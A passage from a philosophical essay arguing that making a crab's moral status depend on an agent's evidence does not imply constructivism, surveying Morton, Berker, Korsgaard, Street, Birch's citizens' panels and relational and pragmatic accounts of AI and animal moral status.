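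Morton argues that principles can't play this part. According to the sentientist's principle, the capacity to suffer is enough to give a being moral status. If that is true, the crab's capacity to suffer fully explains its status, and the principle adds nothing. The realist could give the principle a role only by rewriting it so that a being has moral status both because it can suffer and because of the principle itself. Sentientists and utilitarians don't mean that, since they are trying to find the non-moral conditions that make moral claims true. Morton concludes that this test would rule out mind-independent moral facts, and a definition shouldn't do that by itself.

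Suppose the crab's moral status depends partly on what the cook remembers of a study and partly on the printed copy on her shelf. Mental facts then don't completely explain the crab's status, so it isn't mind-dependent. If she memorises the study and burns the copy, the crab's status becomes mind-dependent. But the truth of realism about crabs can't depend on where the cook keeps her evidence.

### Two kinds of grounding

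Kit Fine distinguishes metaphysical grounding from normative grounding. The fact that a ball is red metaphysically grounds the fact that it is coloured. If utilitarianism is true, the fact that an act maximizes happiness normatively grounds the fact that it is right. Perhaps a moral fact is mind-dependent only if mental facts ground it metaphysically. If so, a utilitarian can be a realist, because she claims only that happiness normatively grounds rightness. A defender of the strong view can also be a realist if she claims only that evidence normatively grounds moral status.

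Morton likes much about this proposal, which also fits everyday explanations. A constructivist could hold that goodness depends metaphysically on our desires and still accept the normative explanation that a particular act was good because it kept a promise.

He objects that the proposal ignores what makes the principles true. Suppose that happiness grounds rightness only normatively, but that the principle of utility is true only because I think it is. The proposal would count every particular fact about right and wrong as mind-independent, even though changing my mind could change which acts are right. Similarly, if evidence normatively grounded the crab's status only because cooks had agreed that it should, the proposal would still count that status as mind-independent.

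### Morton's own test

Morton concludes that a moral fact is mind-dependent just when the principle that links it to its non-moral grounds is mind-dependent. A principle is mind-dependent just when mental facts ground it without themselves depending on moral facts. Whether a utilitarian is a realist therefore depends on why she thinks the principle of utility is true. She makes morality mind-dependent if she thinks the principle is true only because people approve of it, but not if she thinks it would be true whatever anyone thought.

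Morton needs to explain how a particular moral fact can inherit mind-dependence from a principle that isn't one of its grounds. One answer is that principles govern moral explanations, much as laws of nature govern causes. A law of gravity is not one of the causes of a ball's motion, but if the law held only because we believed in it, the ball's path would depend on our beliefs. Morton doesn't commit himself to this picture, but he thinks it shows how the inheritance could work.

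The strong view's formula for moral status is also a linking principle, which we can call the evidence principle. A realist could hold that this principle is true whatever anyone thinks of it, while a constructivist could hold that it is true because agents endorse it, or would endorse it under suitable conditions.

We can tell these two positions apart by separately varying the evidence and what agents endorse. Suppose the crab actually feels nothing. If a study raises the chance of pain from 0.3 to 0.8, the realist and the constructivist agree that the crab's status rises to 0.8. Now suppose the evidence stays at 0.3, but all agents reject the evidence principle and endorse sentientism, even under the best conditions for reasoning. The realist says that the crab's status is still 0.3 and that the agents are mistaken. The constructivist says that its status is now 0, because sentientism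 has become the true principle and the crab can't suffer. The strong view is compatible with both answers, so it doesn't imply constructivism.

Morton defines a moral fact as mind-dependent if "some" principle linking it to its grounds is mind-dependent. This definition needs a small repair, changing "some" to "every". Suppose boiling a crab is wrong both because it hurts the crab and because the cook promised her daughter not to do it. Suppose also that the principle about promises depends on people's attitudes, but the principle about pain doesn't. Morton wants to call the wrongness mind-independent in such cases, because it has at least one mind-independent source. His current definition makes it mind-dependent, because the principle about promises is.

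Gideon Rosen put a more serious objection to Morton. The standard example of mind-dependence, from Plato's *Euthyphro*, is the view that acts are pious because the gods love them. But someone could claim that the gods' love makes acts pious and that this principle is true independently of any mind. On Morton's test, piety would then be mind-independent. Morton replies that taking the example at face value would exclude everyday explanations, such as that Euthyphro acted impiously because he was prosecuting his father. A better reading, he says, is that the gods' love makes it true that prosecuting one's father is impious.

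That may work for Plato, but a philosopher could insist that crabs have moral status if and only if people are fond of them, and that this principle is true whatever anyone thinks of it. Many would hesitate to call her a realist about moral status. The cook's evidence differs from fondness, though both are facts about us, because it doesn't depend on what she likes or wants. If she is dismayed to learn that crabs probably feel pain, her dismay doesn't change her evidence. Even if status based on fondness is too close to our attitudes for realism, it doesn't follow that status based on evidence is.

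### Stances towards a standard

Russ Shafer-Landau's version of the test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normativity reports it, is about what makes moral standards true. In his terms, realists think the standards are stance-independent, meaning that they aren't made true by being ratified from any actual or hypothetical point of view. This test is narrower than Morton's because it counts only attitudes towards the standard, not other mental facts.

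The narrower test seems better. Cuneo argues that the essences of things can explain fundamental moral facts. For instance, someone might think that suffering calls for relief simply because of what suffering is. This idea is clearly realist. But the nature of suffering is arguably a mental fact, so on Morton's wording the principle that suffering calls for relief might count as mind-dependent. It isn't stance-dependent, because nobody's approval of the principle is part of the explanation.

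Cuneo's own definition is broader, because it counts any attitudinal state as a stance. If the cook's evidence includes her beliefs, a full account of the crab's status on the strong view will include a stance. The same is true of a full account of why a malicious lie is worse than a kind one. Cuneo can accept this, because he requires only that a range of moral facts be stance-independent. For the argument about evidence, the useful question is whether the evidence principle itself holds because of a stance.

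The narrower test also answers Morton's demand for a rationale. People could create a standard by accepting, endorsing or choosing it, and constructivists think this is what happens in morality. Suffering and having evidence about crabs are not ways of creating a standard.

The table shows how each test applies to sentientism and to the strong evidence-relative view. "Open" means that the answer depends on a claim beyond the view itself.

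| What would make status mind-dependent | Sentientism | Strong evidence-relative view |
|---|---|---|
| It depends on any mental fact | Yes | Yes, if having evidence is a mental fact |
| It depends on a certain kind of mental state | Only if the list includes suffering | No for desires or value judgements; perhaps for beliefs |
| It depends on the agent's own mind | No, except for her own status | Yes if her own evidence counts; not if only other people's does |
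| Mental facts explain it completely | Yes | Only if the evidence and what it supports are wholly mental |
| Mental facts ground it metaphysically | Open | Open |
| Its linking principle depends on mental facts | Open | Open |
| Its linking principle holds because of a stance towards it | Open | Open |

### Is evidence a mental fact?

Several of these answers depend on what evidence is. A detective calls a bloodstained knife evidence, which is not a mental state. Philosophers often use the word for a person's experiences, her justified beliefs, or the facts she knows. The fact that some hermit crabs left their shells is not about any human mind, but it is part of the cook's evidence only if she has some access to it, for example by reading about it.

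On the strong view, moral status depends on the evidence that a particular agent has at a particular time, so it depends partly on minds, and Premise 2 is true to that extent. However, it also depends on the probability that her evidence supports, which is not simply how confident she feels. If status depended on her confidence instead, the view would be belief-relative, and a cook could lower a crab's status by ignoring a good study.

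What the evidence supports seems to be a normative matter, since it concerns how confident the cook ought to be. This matters because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normativity doesn't count a view as mind-dependent if its grounds include normative facts that don't rest on minds. The entry's example is the view that we have reason to do whatever an ideally rational agent would want in our situation. If rationality is an irreducible normative property, that view isn't mind-dependent, even though it mentions what someone would want. Similarly, if standards of evidence don't rest on minds, the crab's evidence-relative status doesn't rest wholly on minds either.

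Someone might reply that probabilities also reflect the assumptions a person starts with, so two cooks could read the same studies and reasonably reach probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. The crab's status would then depend more on the cook. But she still wouldn't be choosing the principle that turns her probability into moral status, so the case for constructivism would be no stronger.

### Some moral facts or all of them

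Suppose, however, that the crab's status did depend on minds in whatever sense realists care about. The philosopher Connie Rosati argues that this could still be compatible with moral realism, because realists can accept that some moral facts are mind-dependent. On her proposal, the mind-independence requirement excludes only views on which *all* moral facts are identical to, or fully grounded in, non-moral facts of a certain type.

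The encyclopedia entry on normativity also stresses the word "all", using Mark Schroeder's example of a dance. Ronnie has a reason to go because he loves dancing, and Bradley has a reason to stay away because he hates it. Almost everyone can accept that these reasons depend on what the two men like, but the claim that all reasons are like this is controversial.

Rosati's point would protect realism about morality as a whole, since a philosopher can be a constructivist about moral status alone. It does less to protect realism about moral status, the kind mentioned in premise 4, because all facts about moral status might depend on minds.

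To tell whether a view is realist, we also have to ask whether its principles depend on minds, not just count the moral facts that do. Utilitarians think that every particular fact about right and wrong depends on happiness or unhappiness. On their view, the principle of utility may be the only moral truth that doesn't, but that is enough for them to be realists. The evidence principle could play the same role for a defender of the strong view.

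A moral standard might depend on minds without being grounded in them. *Mind independence versus mind nongroundedness* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of objectivism. One is the view that moral standards hold independently of any mind, and the other is the weaker view that no mind grounds them. The article uses this distinction to clarify two positions that are hard to classify, David Wiggins's "sensible subjectivism" and Christine Korsgaard's voluntarism, which traces our obligations to the will of rational agents.

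A moral standard might hold only in worlds that contain minds, even though no mind makes it true. Similarly, a match won't light without oxygen, but we say it lit because someone struck it. On the strong view, a crab in a world without inquirers would have no moral status for anyone, because nobody would have any evidence about it. The crab's status therefore depends on there being minds. It doesn't follow that a mind grounds the evidence principle, or even that the principle would be false in a world without inquirers. It might just have no agents to apply to.

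### Relativism is a separate matter

Another reason the strong view may seem anti-realist is that the same crab can have different statuses for different people, as in the case of the cook and the diner. This can make moral status look subjective.

This is relativism, which isn't a form of anti-realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism explains. Someone who thinks that people of different castes have different duties may believe that this is an objective fact about the universe. His view is objectionable, but it is a realist view. Relativism is the opposite of absolutism, the view that moral claims are true without being relative to any person or group. A constructivist can be an absolutist, for instance if she thinks that all rational agents would agree on a single set of principles.

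According to the same entry, many studies meant to test whether ordinary people believe in objective morality seem to have tested whether they are absolutists instead.

Even so, the worry about the cook and the diner may point to a real loss of objectivity. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, contrasts the realist idea of objectivity as independence from attitudes with an anti-realist idea he calls standpoint-invariance. Something standpoint-invariant holds from every standpoint, though it may hold because of our attitudes. If the evidence principle is stance-independent, the strong view can make moral status objective in the realist's sense, but a particular crab's status still isn't standpoint-invariant, because it changes with the evidence of whoever is considering the crab. Some constructivist theories do the reverse, making morality standpoint-invariant but dependent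 on attitudes. The lack of standpoint-invariance would explain why the strong view seems to make morality less objective, even though it is compatible with realism.

### If principles only summarise

Morton's test gives principles an importance that not all philosophers think they have. Berker, in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, argues that principles describe moral explanations but take no part in them. Breaking a promise makes an act wrong, at least other things being equal. On Berker's view, the principle that promise-breaking makes acts wrong describes such cases in general terms but doesn't help make any particular act wrong.

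Berker supports this with a dilemma. If the principle is that breaking a promise fully makes an act wrong, then the broken promise explains the wrongness without the principle's help. This is close to Morton's reason for keeping principles out of the grounds. If the principle is only that breaking a promise is always and necessarily wrong, it can't help to explain anything. Necessarily, anything red and round is red, but we don't explain why a ball is red by citing this necessity and the fact that the ball is red and round.

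Berker also rejects the idea that principles govern moral explanations from outside. He argues that if governing is simply what a moral law does, then the law must be partly about itself, because it connects broken promises to wrongness by way of that very law. He compares such circular facts to the sentence "This sentence is true", since nothing independent settles whether they hold.

If Berker is right, Morton's test faces a problem, because a particular moral fact can't inherit mind-dependence from a principle that plays no part in explaining it. Morton himself says it would be perplexing for mind-dependence to pass from principles to particular facts if principles merely described patterns.

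The utilitarian puzzle might also return. Berker leaves open what grounds principles, but particular explanations might. The principle of utility would then be grounded partly in the fact that this act is right because it maximizes happiness, and in similar facts about other acts. Some philosophers also think that when one fact grounds another, it also grounds the fact that it does so. If both views are correct, facts about happiness would help ground the principle of utility, and utilitarians would again seem to make morality mind-dependent just by being utilitarians.

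In *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, Fogal and Risberg argue that moral principles help to explain particular moral facts. They start from the widely accepted claim that two things exactly alike in their natural properties, including their relations to other things, must also be alike morally. If one crab has moral status, so does any crab just like it in the same circumstances. A principle that applied to both crabs would explain why. They argue that if principles only summarise particular explanations, it remains unexplained why the crabs must be morally alike.

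This is a serious drawback of Berker's view. He could reply that the same grounds always have the same moral results and that this needs no explanation. But a general truth of that kind would do much of what other philosophers want principles to do.

Even if Berker is right, we can still ask the realist's question about particular explanations. Suppose the cook's evidence gives the crab a status of 0.3. We can ask why the evidence has this effect. A constructivist will answer that agents endorse, or would endorse, counting evidence this way. A realist may answer that the evidence has this effect because of what moral status is, or that there is no further explanation. Berker allows that facts about what grounds moral facts may be normative facts with no further ground.

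To avoid the utilitarian puzzle, this version of the test should refer to stances, not to mental facts in general. Realism isn't threatened if happiness helps to explain why happiness makes acts right, but it would be if happiness counted because somebody approved of it as a standard of rightness. The disagreement between Berker and his critics therefore affects where we should look for a stance, but it doesn't restore the argument from evidence to constructivism.

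### Where the inference fails

The argument fails at premise 4. Premises 1 and 2 support only the claim that mental facts about the cook are among the grounds of the crab's moral status. Realism about moral status is compatible with that kind of dependence on minds, just as it is compatible with moral status being grounded in the crab's capacity to suffer.

Premise 4 is true if "depends on minds" means that the basic principles of moral status hold only because of someone's stance towards them, since realism about moral status would then be false. But on that reading, premise 2 would have to mean that the cook's evidence is a stance of this kind, which it isn't. Her evidence is about crabs, and she could have all of it without ever having thought about the evidence principle. So the argument uses "depends on minds" in one sense to reach step 3 and in another to get from there to anti-realism.

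The diamond's price changes with our opinion of its worth. But if we all came to think that crabs mattered more, without any new evidence about them, their status on the strong view would stay at 0.3, and we would be wrong about it.

None of this shows that realism is true or makes the strong view more plausible. That view still gives moral status to a film prop and denies it to a patient in agony. Its defender also has to say whose evidence counts and how much status a given probability confers, and she might say that a fair procedure among agents settles both. The procedure, rather than the dependence on evidence, would then make moral status something we construct.

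## Where constructivism does enter

Premise 5 of the original argument is that if realism about moral status is false, constructivism about it is true. The premise fails as it stands, because a simple subjectivist rejects realism without being a constructivist. Such a subjectivist thinks that a crab matters for a cook if and only if the cook cares about it.

An account of moral status becomes constructivist only when its defender adds a claim about a standpoint or a procedure. The claim might concern the principle that determines which beings matter, the precautions we take for them, their status itself, or our standards for judging evidence.

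### Korsgaard on having a good of one's own

Christine Korsgaard applies Kantian constructivism to animals in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She thinks that all value is "tethered" to some creature, meaning that whatever is good is good for someone. If a diner says that humans are simply more important than crabs, Korsgaard would ask "to whom?" If the crab feels anything, each life is more important to the creature living it.

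In her view, something can still be absolutely good if it is good from every point of view. Her argument that we must treat an animal's good this way runs roughly as follows.

1. A sentient animal has a good of its own. It experiences what helps or harms its functioning as pleasant or painful, and it acts accordingly.
2. Humans are animals of this kind. When we pursue our own good, we treat it as something that everyone has reason to respect, so we take ourselves to be ends in ourselves.
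3. We claim this standing as creatures for whom things can be good or bad, and not only as rational beings. Someone with toothache thinks her pain matters because it hurts.
4. So we are committed to treating every creature with a good of its own as an end in itself.

Korsgaard departs from Kant at step 3. She distinguishes an active sense of being an end in oneself, which involves making moral laws through reason, from a passive sense, which involves having one's good count for everyone. Kant thought only rational beings were ends in either sense. Korsgaard agrees that only they can make moral laws, but thinks those laws also protect other creatures.

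On this account, the principle that any creature with a good of its own matters comes from the agent's standpoint, and evidence about crabs plays no part in establishing it. Given the principle, the crab's status depends on whether it can feel pain, and the 0.3 measures only our ignorance, just as it does for a realist who accepts sentientism. Korsgaard and the realist would protect the same crabs but disagree about why the principle holds. Korsgaard traces it to what agents commit themselves to by valuing anything, while the realist thinks it would hold even without that commitment.

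Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, argues that Korsgaard's view is attractive because it explains the grip morality has on us. If "crabs matter" were just a fact about the universe, the cook could ask what it had to do with her. Korsgaard can answer that the cook makes the same claim for herself whenever she takes a painkiller.

But Samuel also doubts that this gives us the right relation to others. If I promise myself to smile at strangers, my duty concerns a passing stranger, but I don't wrong him by looking grumpy. Similarly, if the cook must spare the crab only to be consistent with how she values herself, she may have a duty about the crab without owing it anything. The crab would then lack moral status in the sense that she could wrong it. Samuel suggests that constructivists adopt an idea that goes back to Fichte and Hegel, that someone is an agent only through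 mutual recognition with other agents. This may explain what the cook owes the diner, but a crab presumably can't recognise anyone as an agent, so it seems to make it even harder to explain how she could owe the crab anything.

### Street and the coherent Caligula

Sharon Street, a Humean constructivist, thinks Korsgaard derives too much from agency. Street imagines an intelligent creature, rather like a worker ant, that values the survival of its queen and colony above everything and sees itself as a mere instrument. The creature values things without taking itself to be an end, so valuing something can't by itself commit an agent to step 2.

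Korsgaard could reply that her argument only needs to work for humans, who do take their own good to matter. But then its conclusion would depend on what humans happen to be like, and she wants it to hold for any rational agent. The argument also has a gap before step 4. Even if the cook must think that her own good matters, she can ask why the crab's concern for its own good should give her a reason, so Korsgaard's question "to whom?" seems to apply to Korsgaard's own conclusion.

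Street's alternative starts from the values an agent already has. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes Street's 2008 definition of constructivism about reasons, which says roughly that something is a reason for an agent if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons. Street thinks that asking what anyone has reason to value apart from all such judgements is like asking whether the Empire State Building is taller without saying taller than what.

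A crab's importance can therefore vary with people's values, but not with their evidence. Suppose the crab does feel pain, and two cooks have read the same studies. One objects to pain wherever it occurs, and the other cares only about human pain, without inconsistency. The crab matters from the first cook's standpoint but not from the second's. Suppose a third cook shares the first one's values but has never read a study. Street tests values in light of the actual non-moral facts, so the crab matters from his standpoint too, and he is mistaken if he thinks otherwise.

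Guardo calls this view subjectivist. The standard objection to it uses Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer, is fully informed, and has no conflicting values. On Street's view, he has reason to torture people and makes no mistake in doing so. Korsgaard would say he has reasoned badly, and a realist would say he is wrong whether or not he has.

Street accepts that such a person is possible but thinks the example misleads us. Real people who enjoy cruelty usually have other values that conflict with it. Anyone without such values would be so unlike us that we should picture an alien, and it is less surprising that an alien's reasons would differ from ours. We would still have every reason, from our own standpoint, to stop him.

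The reply works less well for crabs. A gourmet who doesn't mind whether his dinner suffered is nothing like an alien, and his values may be fully coherent. If he dislikes suffering in general, evidence that crabs feel pain gives him a reason to change his habits, and Street can try to persuade him with it. She can also support laws against boiling crabs alive, even if he isn't persuaded. But if nothing in his values favours crabs, a crab's suffering gives him no reason to spare it. A being's moral status should give reasons to every moral agent, including the Martian. So Street must either deny that crabs have moral status in this sense or say that they have it only from some standpoints.

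### What a citizens' panel decides

A constructivist might prefer a public procedure to an individual's standpoint. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) proposes that experts judge whether an animal is a sentience candidate, a status that depends on the evidence, and that a citizens' panel judge which precautions are proportionate. The panel is a random sample of at least 150 people, who hear the evidence together, discuss it in groups of 10 to 25 and then vote. They test each proposal for permissibility in principle, adequacy, reasonable necessity and consistency. Elected representatives may then adopt, amend or overturn the panel's recommendations.

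Birch wants to avoid what he calls the tyranny of expert values. In March 2020, scientific advisers urged the British government to close schools because of Covid-19. Their advice assumed that the harm to children mattered less than the harm high infection rates would do, especially to clinically vulnerable people, and no democratic process examined that judgement. Birch says that adding moral philosophers to the committee would not have solved the problem, because they have no special insight into "a mysterious realm of ethical facts".

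That remark may suggest that a panel's vote makes its answer right. John Rawls's distinction between imperfect and pure procedures in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) helps here. A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure because it should convict the defendant if and only if he is guilty, but it may convict an innocent man even when it follows every rule. A series of fair bets is a pure procedure because no independent standard determines how much money each gambler should end up with. The result is fair because the bets were fair.

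Suppose a panel votes against requiring cooks to stun crabs. If the panel is like a trial, it may have made a mistake, even if everyone should obey its decision for the time being. The constructivist reading instead treats the panel as being like a series of fair bets, so there was no independently correct answer for it to miss.

Birch does not commit himself to constructivism. He says that both realists and anti-realists can value inclusive discussion, and he sympathizes with several anti-realist views, including quasi-realism. He also proposes, for panels to debate, that a ban on boiling sentience candidates alive without stunning them would be proportionate. If a panel rejected the proposal, he could presumably still think it was right.

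He does say the hope is that a panel will reach the decision society as a whole would have reached if everyone had been informed and had time to deliberate. This standard sounds constructivist because it is set by what people would decide under good conditions. The panel is an imperfect way of estimating that decision, and it can be wrong simply by chance. If 60 per cent of an informed public would require stunning, a majority of a random panel of 150 would oppose it only about 0.5 per cent of the time. If 52 per cent would require it, the figure is about 28 per cent.

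Anyone who thinks the actual vote makes the answer right also has to worry about who writes the options. Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly, chose its climate policies from shortlists drawn up by experts, and Birch notes that some radical options seem to have been missing, such as a carbon tax of £500 a tonne. The right answer about crabs shouldn't depend on which options were left off a list. Birch suggests publishing the options early and letting outsiders add to them. A defender of the pure reading could make this a condition of a fair procedure, just as the bets have to be fair.

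But even on the pure reading, the panel constructs only the precautions. It would settle whether a crab's suffering was gratuitous, since Birch defines gratuitous suffering partly by whether people took proportionate steps to prevent it. The panel starts from the duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, so it would not settle whether the crab's suffering counts at all. A constructivist about moral status would have to add that crabs matter only because a fair panel would protect them for their own sake.

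### Conferring status and ascribing it

Several recent writers say that people decide or confer moral status. It is often unclear whether they mean that we create the status, as a minister makes a couple married by pronouncing them so, or only report it, as a doctor does when pronouncing a patient dead.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, reject what they call the properties approach, in which we first decide which property gives a being moral status and then check whether the being has it. In their view, we first meet animals and machines in social situations and treat some of them as significant, and only afterwards "find" the properties that justify this. They write that moral status is "decided and conferred" according to social relationships. Coeckelbergh adds that the language we use to declare that something has moral status helps to create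 that status.

This puts us in the minister's position, but their arguments fit the doctor equally well. They argue that language, technology and existing relationships have already shaped how we see a being by the time we ascribe moral status to it. That is surely true of crabs, which most people first encounter as food. They also argue that we can't know what a being is in itself, only how it appears to us. A doctor's training also shapes what he sees, and he too has only appearances to go on, but whether his patient is dead doesn't depend on him. Both arguments concern how we ascribe moral status. To support a conclusion about what it is to have moral status, they need the further premise that to matter just is to stand in a certain relationship with us.

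That premise would cause trouble for Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's own criticism of factory farming, in which they object to practices that turn animals from a "who" into a "what". If animals' status comes only from how we relate to them, an industry that relates to them as raw material hasn't overlooked anything about their status. They could reply, following Emmanuel Levinas, that we face a demand when we meet an animal, before we decide anything. This is a better basis for criticism, but it means the animal's claim on us doesn't depend on our conferring it.

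Critics have raised two other objections. The first is that the relational approach leads to relativism. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that once a community has established a being's moral status, that status is a social fact, which individuals can't change at will. This gives status some stability, but the exclusion of a group can also be a stable social fact. Henrik Skaug Sætra raises the second objection, that how we relate to a being depends on its properties, so properties determine its moral status after all. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that properties do count, but as they appear to us within a relationship. This gives appearances a role rather like that of evidence, but the two can conflict. A robot with large eyes may appear to suffer even to someone who has excellent evidence that it doesn't.

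Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, make a more practical proposal. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for various reasons, especially to solve problems. Societies can grant some parts of the bundle without others, much as a tenant can farm a field that only the landlord can sell. Under maritime law, for example, a court can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay for the harm it caused, because its owners may be out of reach. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people.

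These are clear cases of conferring, because legislatures and courts make legal persons. Leibo and colleagues extend the idea to morality, claiming that explicit norms create legal persons and implicit norms create moral ones. For them, a right to do something is the ability to do it without sanction. If rights against mistreatment work the same way, crabs have none in a town where nobody disapproves of boiling them alive, and slaves had none in a society where nobody objected to beating them.

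They reply that we can use one set of norms to criticise another without any "authority of Truth". They also observe that a community is more likely to reject a philosopher's argument for veganism than to change its way of life. This is probably right, but it concerns what persuades people, and an argument that crabs matter may be sound even if the whole community ignores it.

Consciousness has no role in their account. They imagine a family that has consulted an AI model of its late grandmother for decades and would object to its deletion whether or not it could feel pain. The example shows that people can have strong reasons to preserve something unconscious, but those reasons may be for the family's sake. In that case the AI would matter the way a wheelchair matters to its owner, and it would not have moral status.

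It is also doubtful that Leibo and colleagues are constructivists. They deny being subjectivists or relativists, because both believe in moral truths and they don't want to talk about moral truth at all. Constructivists also believe in moral truths. So a view on which society makes moral status need not be constructivist, which is another reason to reject premise 5.

The strongest-sounding claim of this kind is actually about ascribing status. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) start from the supposed fact that humans are "the only arbiters of AI status", because humans develop all our ethical frameworks and nobody can judge from outside the human perspective. But humans also developed chemistry, and that doesn't let us decide whether diamonds contain carbon.

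Zhou and colleagues treat conscious experience as the basis of moral patienthood, and think it deeply uncertain whether an AI system could have any. They recommend presuming that AI systems are not conscious until there is compelling evidence that they are, and compare this to the presumption of innocence. If a conscious machine existed, we would follow their presumption by treating it as unconscious until we had that evidence, and we would be wrong about it in the meantime.

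### Constructed standards of evidence

Constructivism can also enter through the strong evidence-relative view, which holds that the crab's status is the probability of pain that the cook's evidence supports. If people construct the standards that determine what evidence supports, they also help determine the crab's status.

Suppose two cooks start out assigning a 0.3 probability to crabs feeling pain, and both then read that crabs trade off shocks against other dangers. By one cook's standards, this behaviour is four times as likely in an animal that feels pain, so her probability rises to about 0.63. By the other cook's standards, behaviour isn't evidence of pain unless the animal's brain resembles ours, so his probability stays at 0.3. If there are correct standards of evidence, at least one of them is probably misjudging the crab. If each cook's standards are correct for that cook, the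 crab's status is 0.63 for one and 0.3 for the other. Its status would also change if the cooks adopted new standards without learning anything new about crabs.

The crab's status would then be much more like the diamond's price. But the evidence principle, which turns a probability into a degree of moral status, might hold whatever anyone thought of it. The crab's status would then still be mind-independent on Morton's test, which concerns only that principle. This makes the test seem unsatisfactory, since people could raise or lower the crab's status by changing how they count evidence. A realist about the evidence principle would have kept very little of what made realism attractive.

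If sentientism is true, on the other hand, constructed standards of evidence can change the cook's evidence-relative duties but not the crab's status.

Street holds a constructivist view of reasons for belief. In *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Guardo argues that this view conflicts with Street's claim that constructivism is true from every normative standpoint. The two might clash because, if good reasons for belief depend on a person's standpoint, it is hard to guarantee that everyone's standpoint will support constructivism.

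A more modest claim is that values influence how scientists handle evidence. *Sentience and society*, a commentary on Birch's book, objects that his framework doesn't take enough account of this. Birch gives questions of fact to experts and questions of value to the public, but an expert who decides whether the evidence is good enough has to consider how bad it would be to get the answer wrong. Suppose that ignoring a crab that feels pain is 19 times as bad as protecting one that doesn't. It then makes sense to treat crabs as feeling pain if the chance that they do is above 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If the chance is 0.3, the experts' verdict therefore depends on how bad they think each error is.

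This gives the public a reason to examine the experts' threshold, but it doesn't imply that values determine the probability, let alone what the crab feels. A panel that lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 would protect more crabs, but it wouldn't change how much any crab matters.

### Beings who cannot take part

If agents construct moral status, they may leave out the beings who most need protection. Crabs, for example, don't reason about principles, sit on panels or declare anyone's moral status.

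Korsgaard has the most direct answer. In her view, the moral law protects any being that has a good of its own, even if that being can't help make the law. Crabs that feel pain are therefore included whether or not anyone speaks for them. This answer depends on her argument, which Street rejects, so Street can't guarantee crabs any protection. She can say only that many people's values already commit them to caring about animals, and that other people's values may change as they learn more.

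The objection has more force against theories in which citizens settle the terms of their life together. For Rawls, someone is a full and equal member of society if and only if she has two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. *Artificial Persons* argues that an AI system could in principle have both powers without feeling anything, and would then be a person in Rawls's sense. A crab would not be one even if it could suffer, because it lacks these powers. The paper argues against adding sentience to the requirements, because citizens can reasonably disagree about what sentience is and which beings have it. It suggests accepting artificial persons and rethinking what different kinds of persons would owe one another.

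A Rawlsian can answer that this construction covers only political justice, so crabs may still have moral status on some other basis. *Artificial Persons* allows that sentience may matter morally. The Rawlsian's answer is reasonable, but it leaves room for crabs to have moral status by limiting how much of morality the citizens construct.

Birch would let a panel co-opt new members to speak for those who can't speak for themselves. For decisions about patients with disorders of consciousness, these members might be relatives or people who have recovered. For crabs or AI systems, the panel would choose people to represent them. The original panel can refuse to co-opt anyone, and Birch accepts that the choice to include others must come from us. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect panels to be conservative and to favour humans. They imagine a philosopher, "Birch+", who accepts all of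 Birch's principles about suffering and concludes that panels of humans would inevitably violate them.

Birch+ says that panels would get the answer wrong, so it must treat them as imperfect procedures. Someone who treats them as pure procedures can object only that leaving crabs unrepresented is unfair. But leaving teacups unrepresented isn't unfair, so leaving out crabs is unfair only if their interests already count, and the procedure was supposed to decide whether they do. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for anyone who wants a procedure to settle moral status from the beginning, because designing the procedure requires some prior view of who matters.

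The relational approach seems to include more beings than its rivals, because a forest or a robot doesn't need to be sentient to stand in a relationship with us. It gives less protection to a crab on the sea floor that nobody will ever meet. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can point to ecological relationships that connect us even to distant animals, but those relationships also connect us to seaweed, so they don't explain why hurting the crab would be worse than hurting the seaweed.

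Leibo and colleagues can cite the Whanganui River, which became a legal person without taking part in anything, because people who cared about it had struggled for more than a century. Where status depends on what is useful, we again have to ask Korsgaard's question of whom it is useful to, since a society might find it very useful for crabs to have no status at all.

Zhou and colleagues openly give priority to humans when human interests conflict with those of AI systems, and they say that even a conscious AI wouldn't automatically have the rights of an animal. They answer the charge of speciesism by saying that the critic is trying to take a view from nowhere. But people who campaign against boiling crabs alive do so from an ordinary human point of view, from which other creatures' pain can matter.

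### Constructivism without uncertainty

To find out which of these accounts need moral status to depend on evidence, we can remove the uncertainty. Suppose researchers discover how experience arises, and everyone becomes certain that crabs feel pain. Korsgaard would still trace crabs' status to what agents commit themselves to, and Street would still trace it to each agent's values. A panel would still have to decide whether stunning was worth the trouble. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would deny that the discovery had settled crabs' status, and Leibo and colleagues would still ask which rights it was useful to give crabs.

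Constructed standards of evidence are different, because the choice between them would not matter if every reasonable standard gave a probability of 1. The strong view would then give the crab full status for everyone.

| Account | What people construct | Who constructs it | Role of evidence about sentience | Must status depend on evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | The principle that any creature with a good of its own matters | Any rational agent | Helps us apply the principle | No |
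| Street | What matters from a given standpoint | Each agent, through her own values | Helps agents see what their values imply | No |
| A panel as a pure procedure | Precautions, or status if we add a further premise | A fair sample of citizens | Informs the panel | No |
| Gunkel and Coeckelbergh | Status itself | People in relationships with the being | None, though appearances matter | No |
| Leibo and colleagues | Bundles of rights and responsibilities | Societies, through their norms | None required | No |
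| Constructed standards of evidence | What the evidence supports | Individuals or communities of inquirers | Determines status, on the strong view | Yes |

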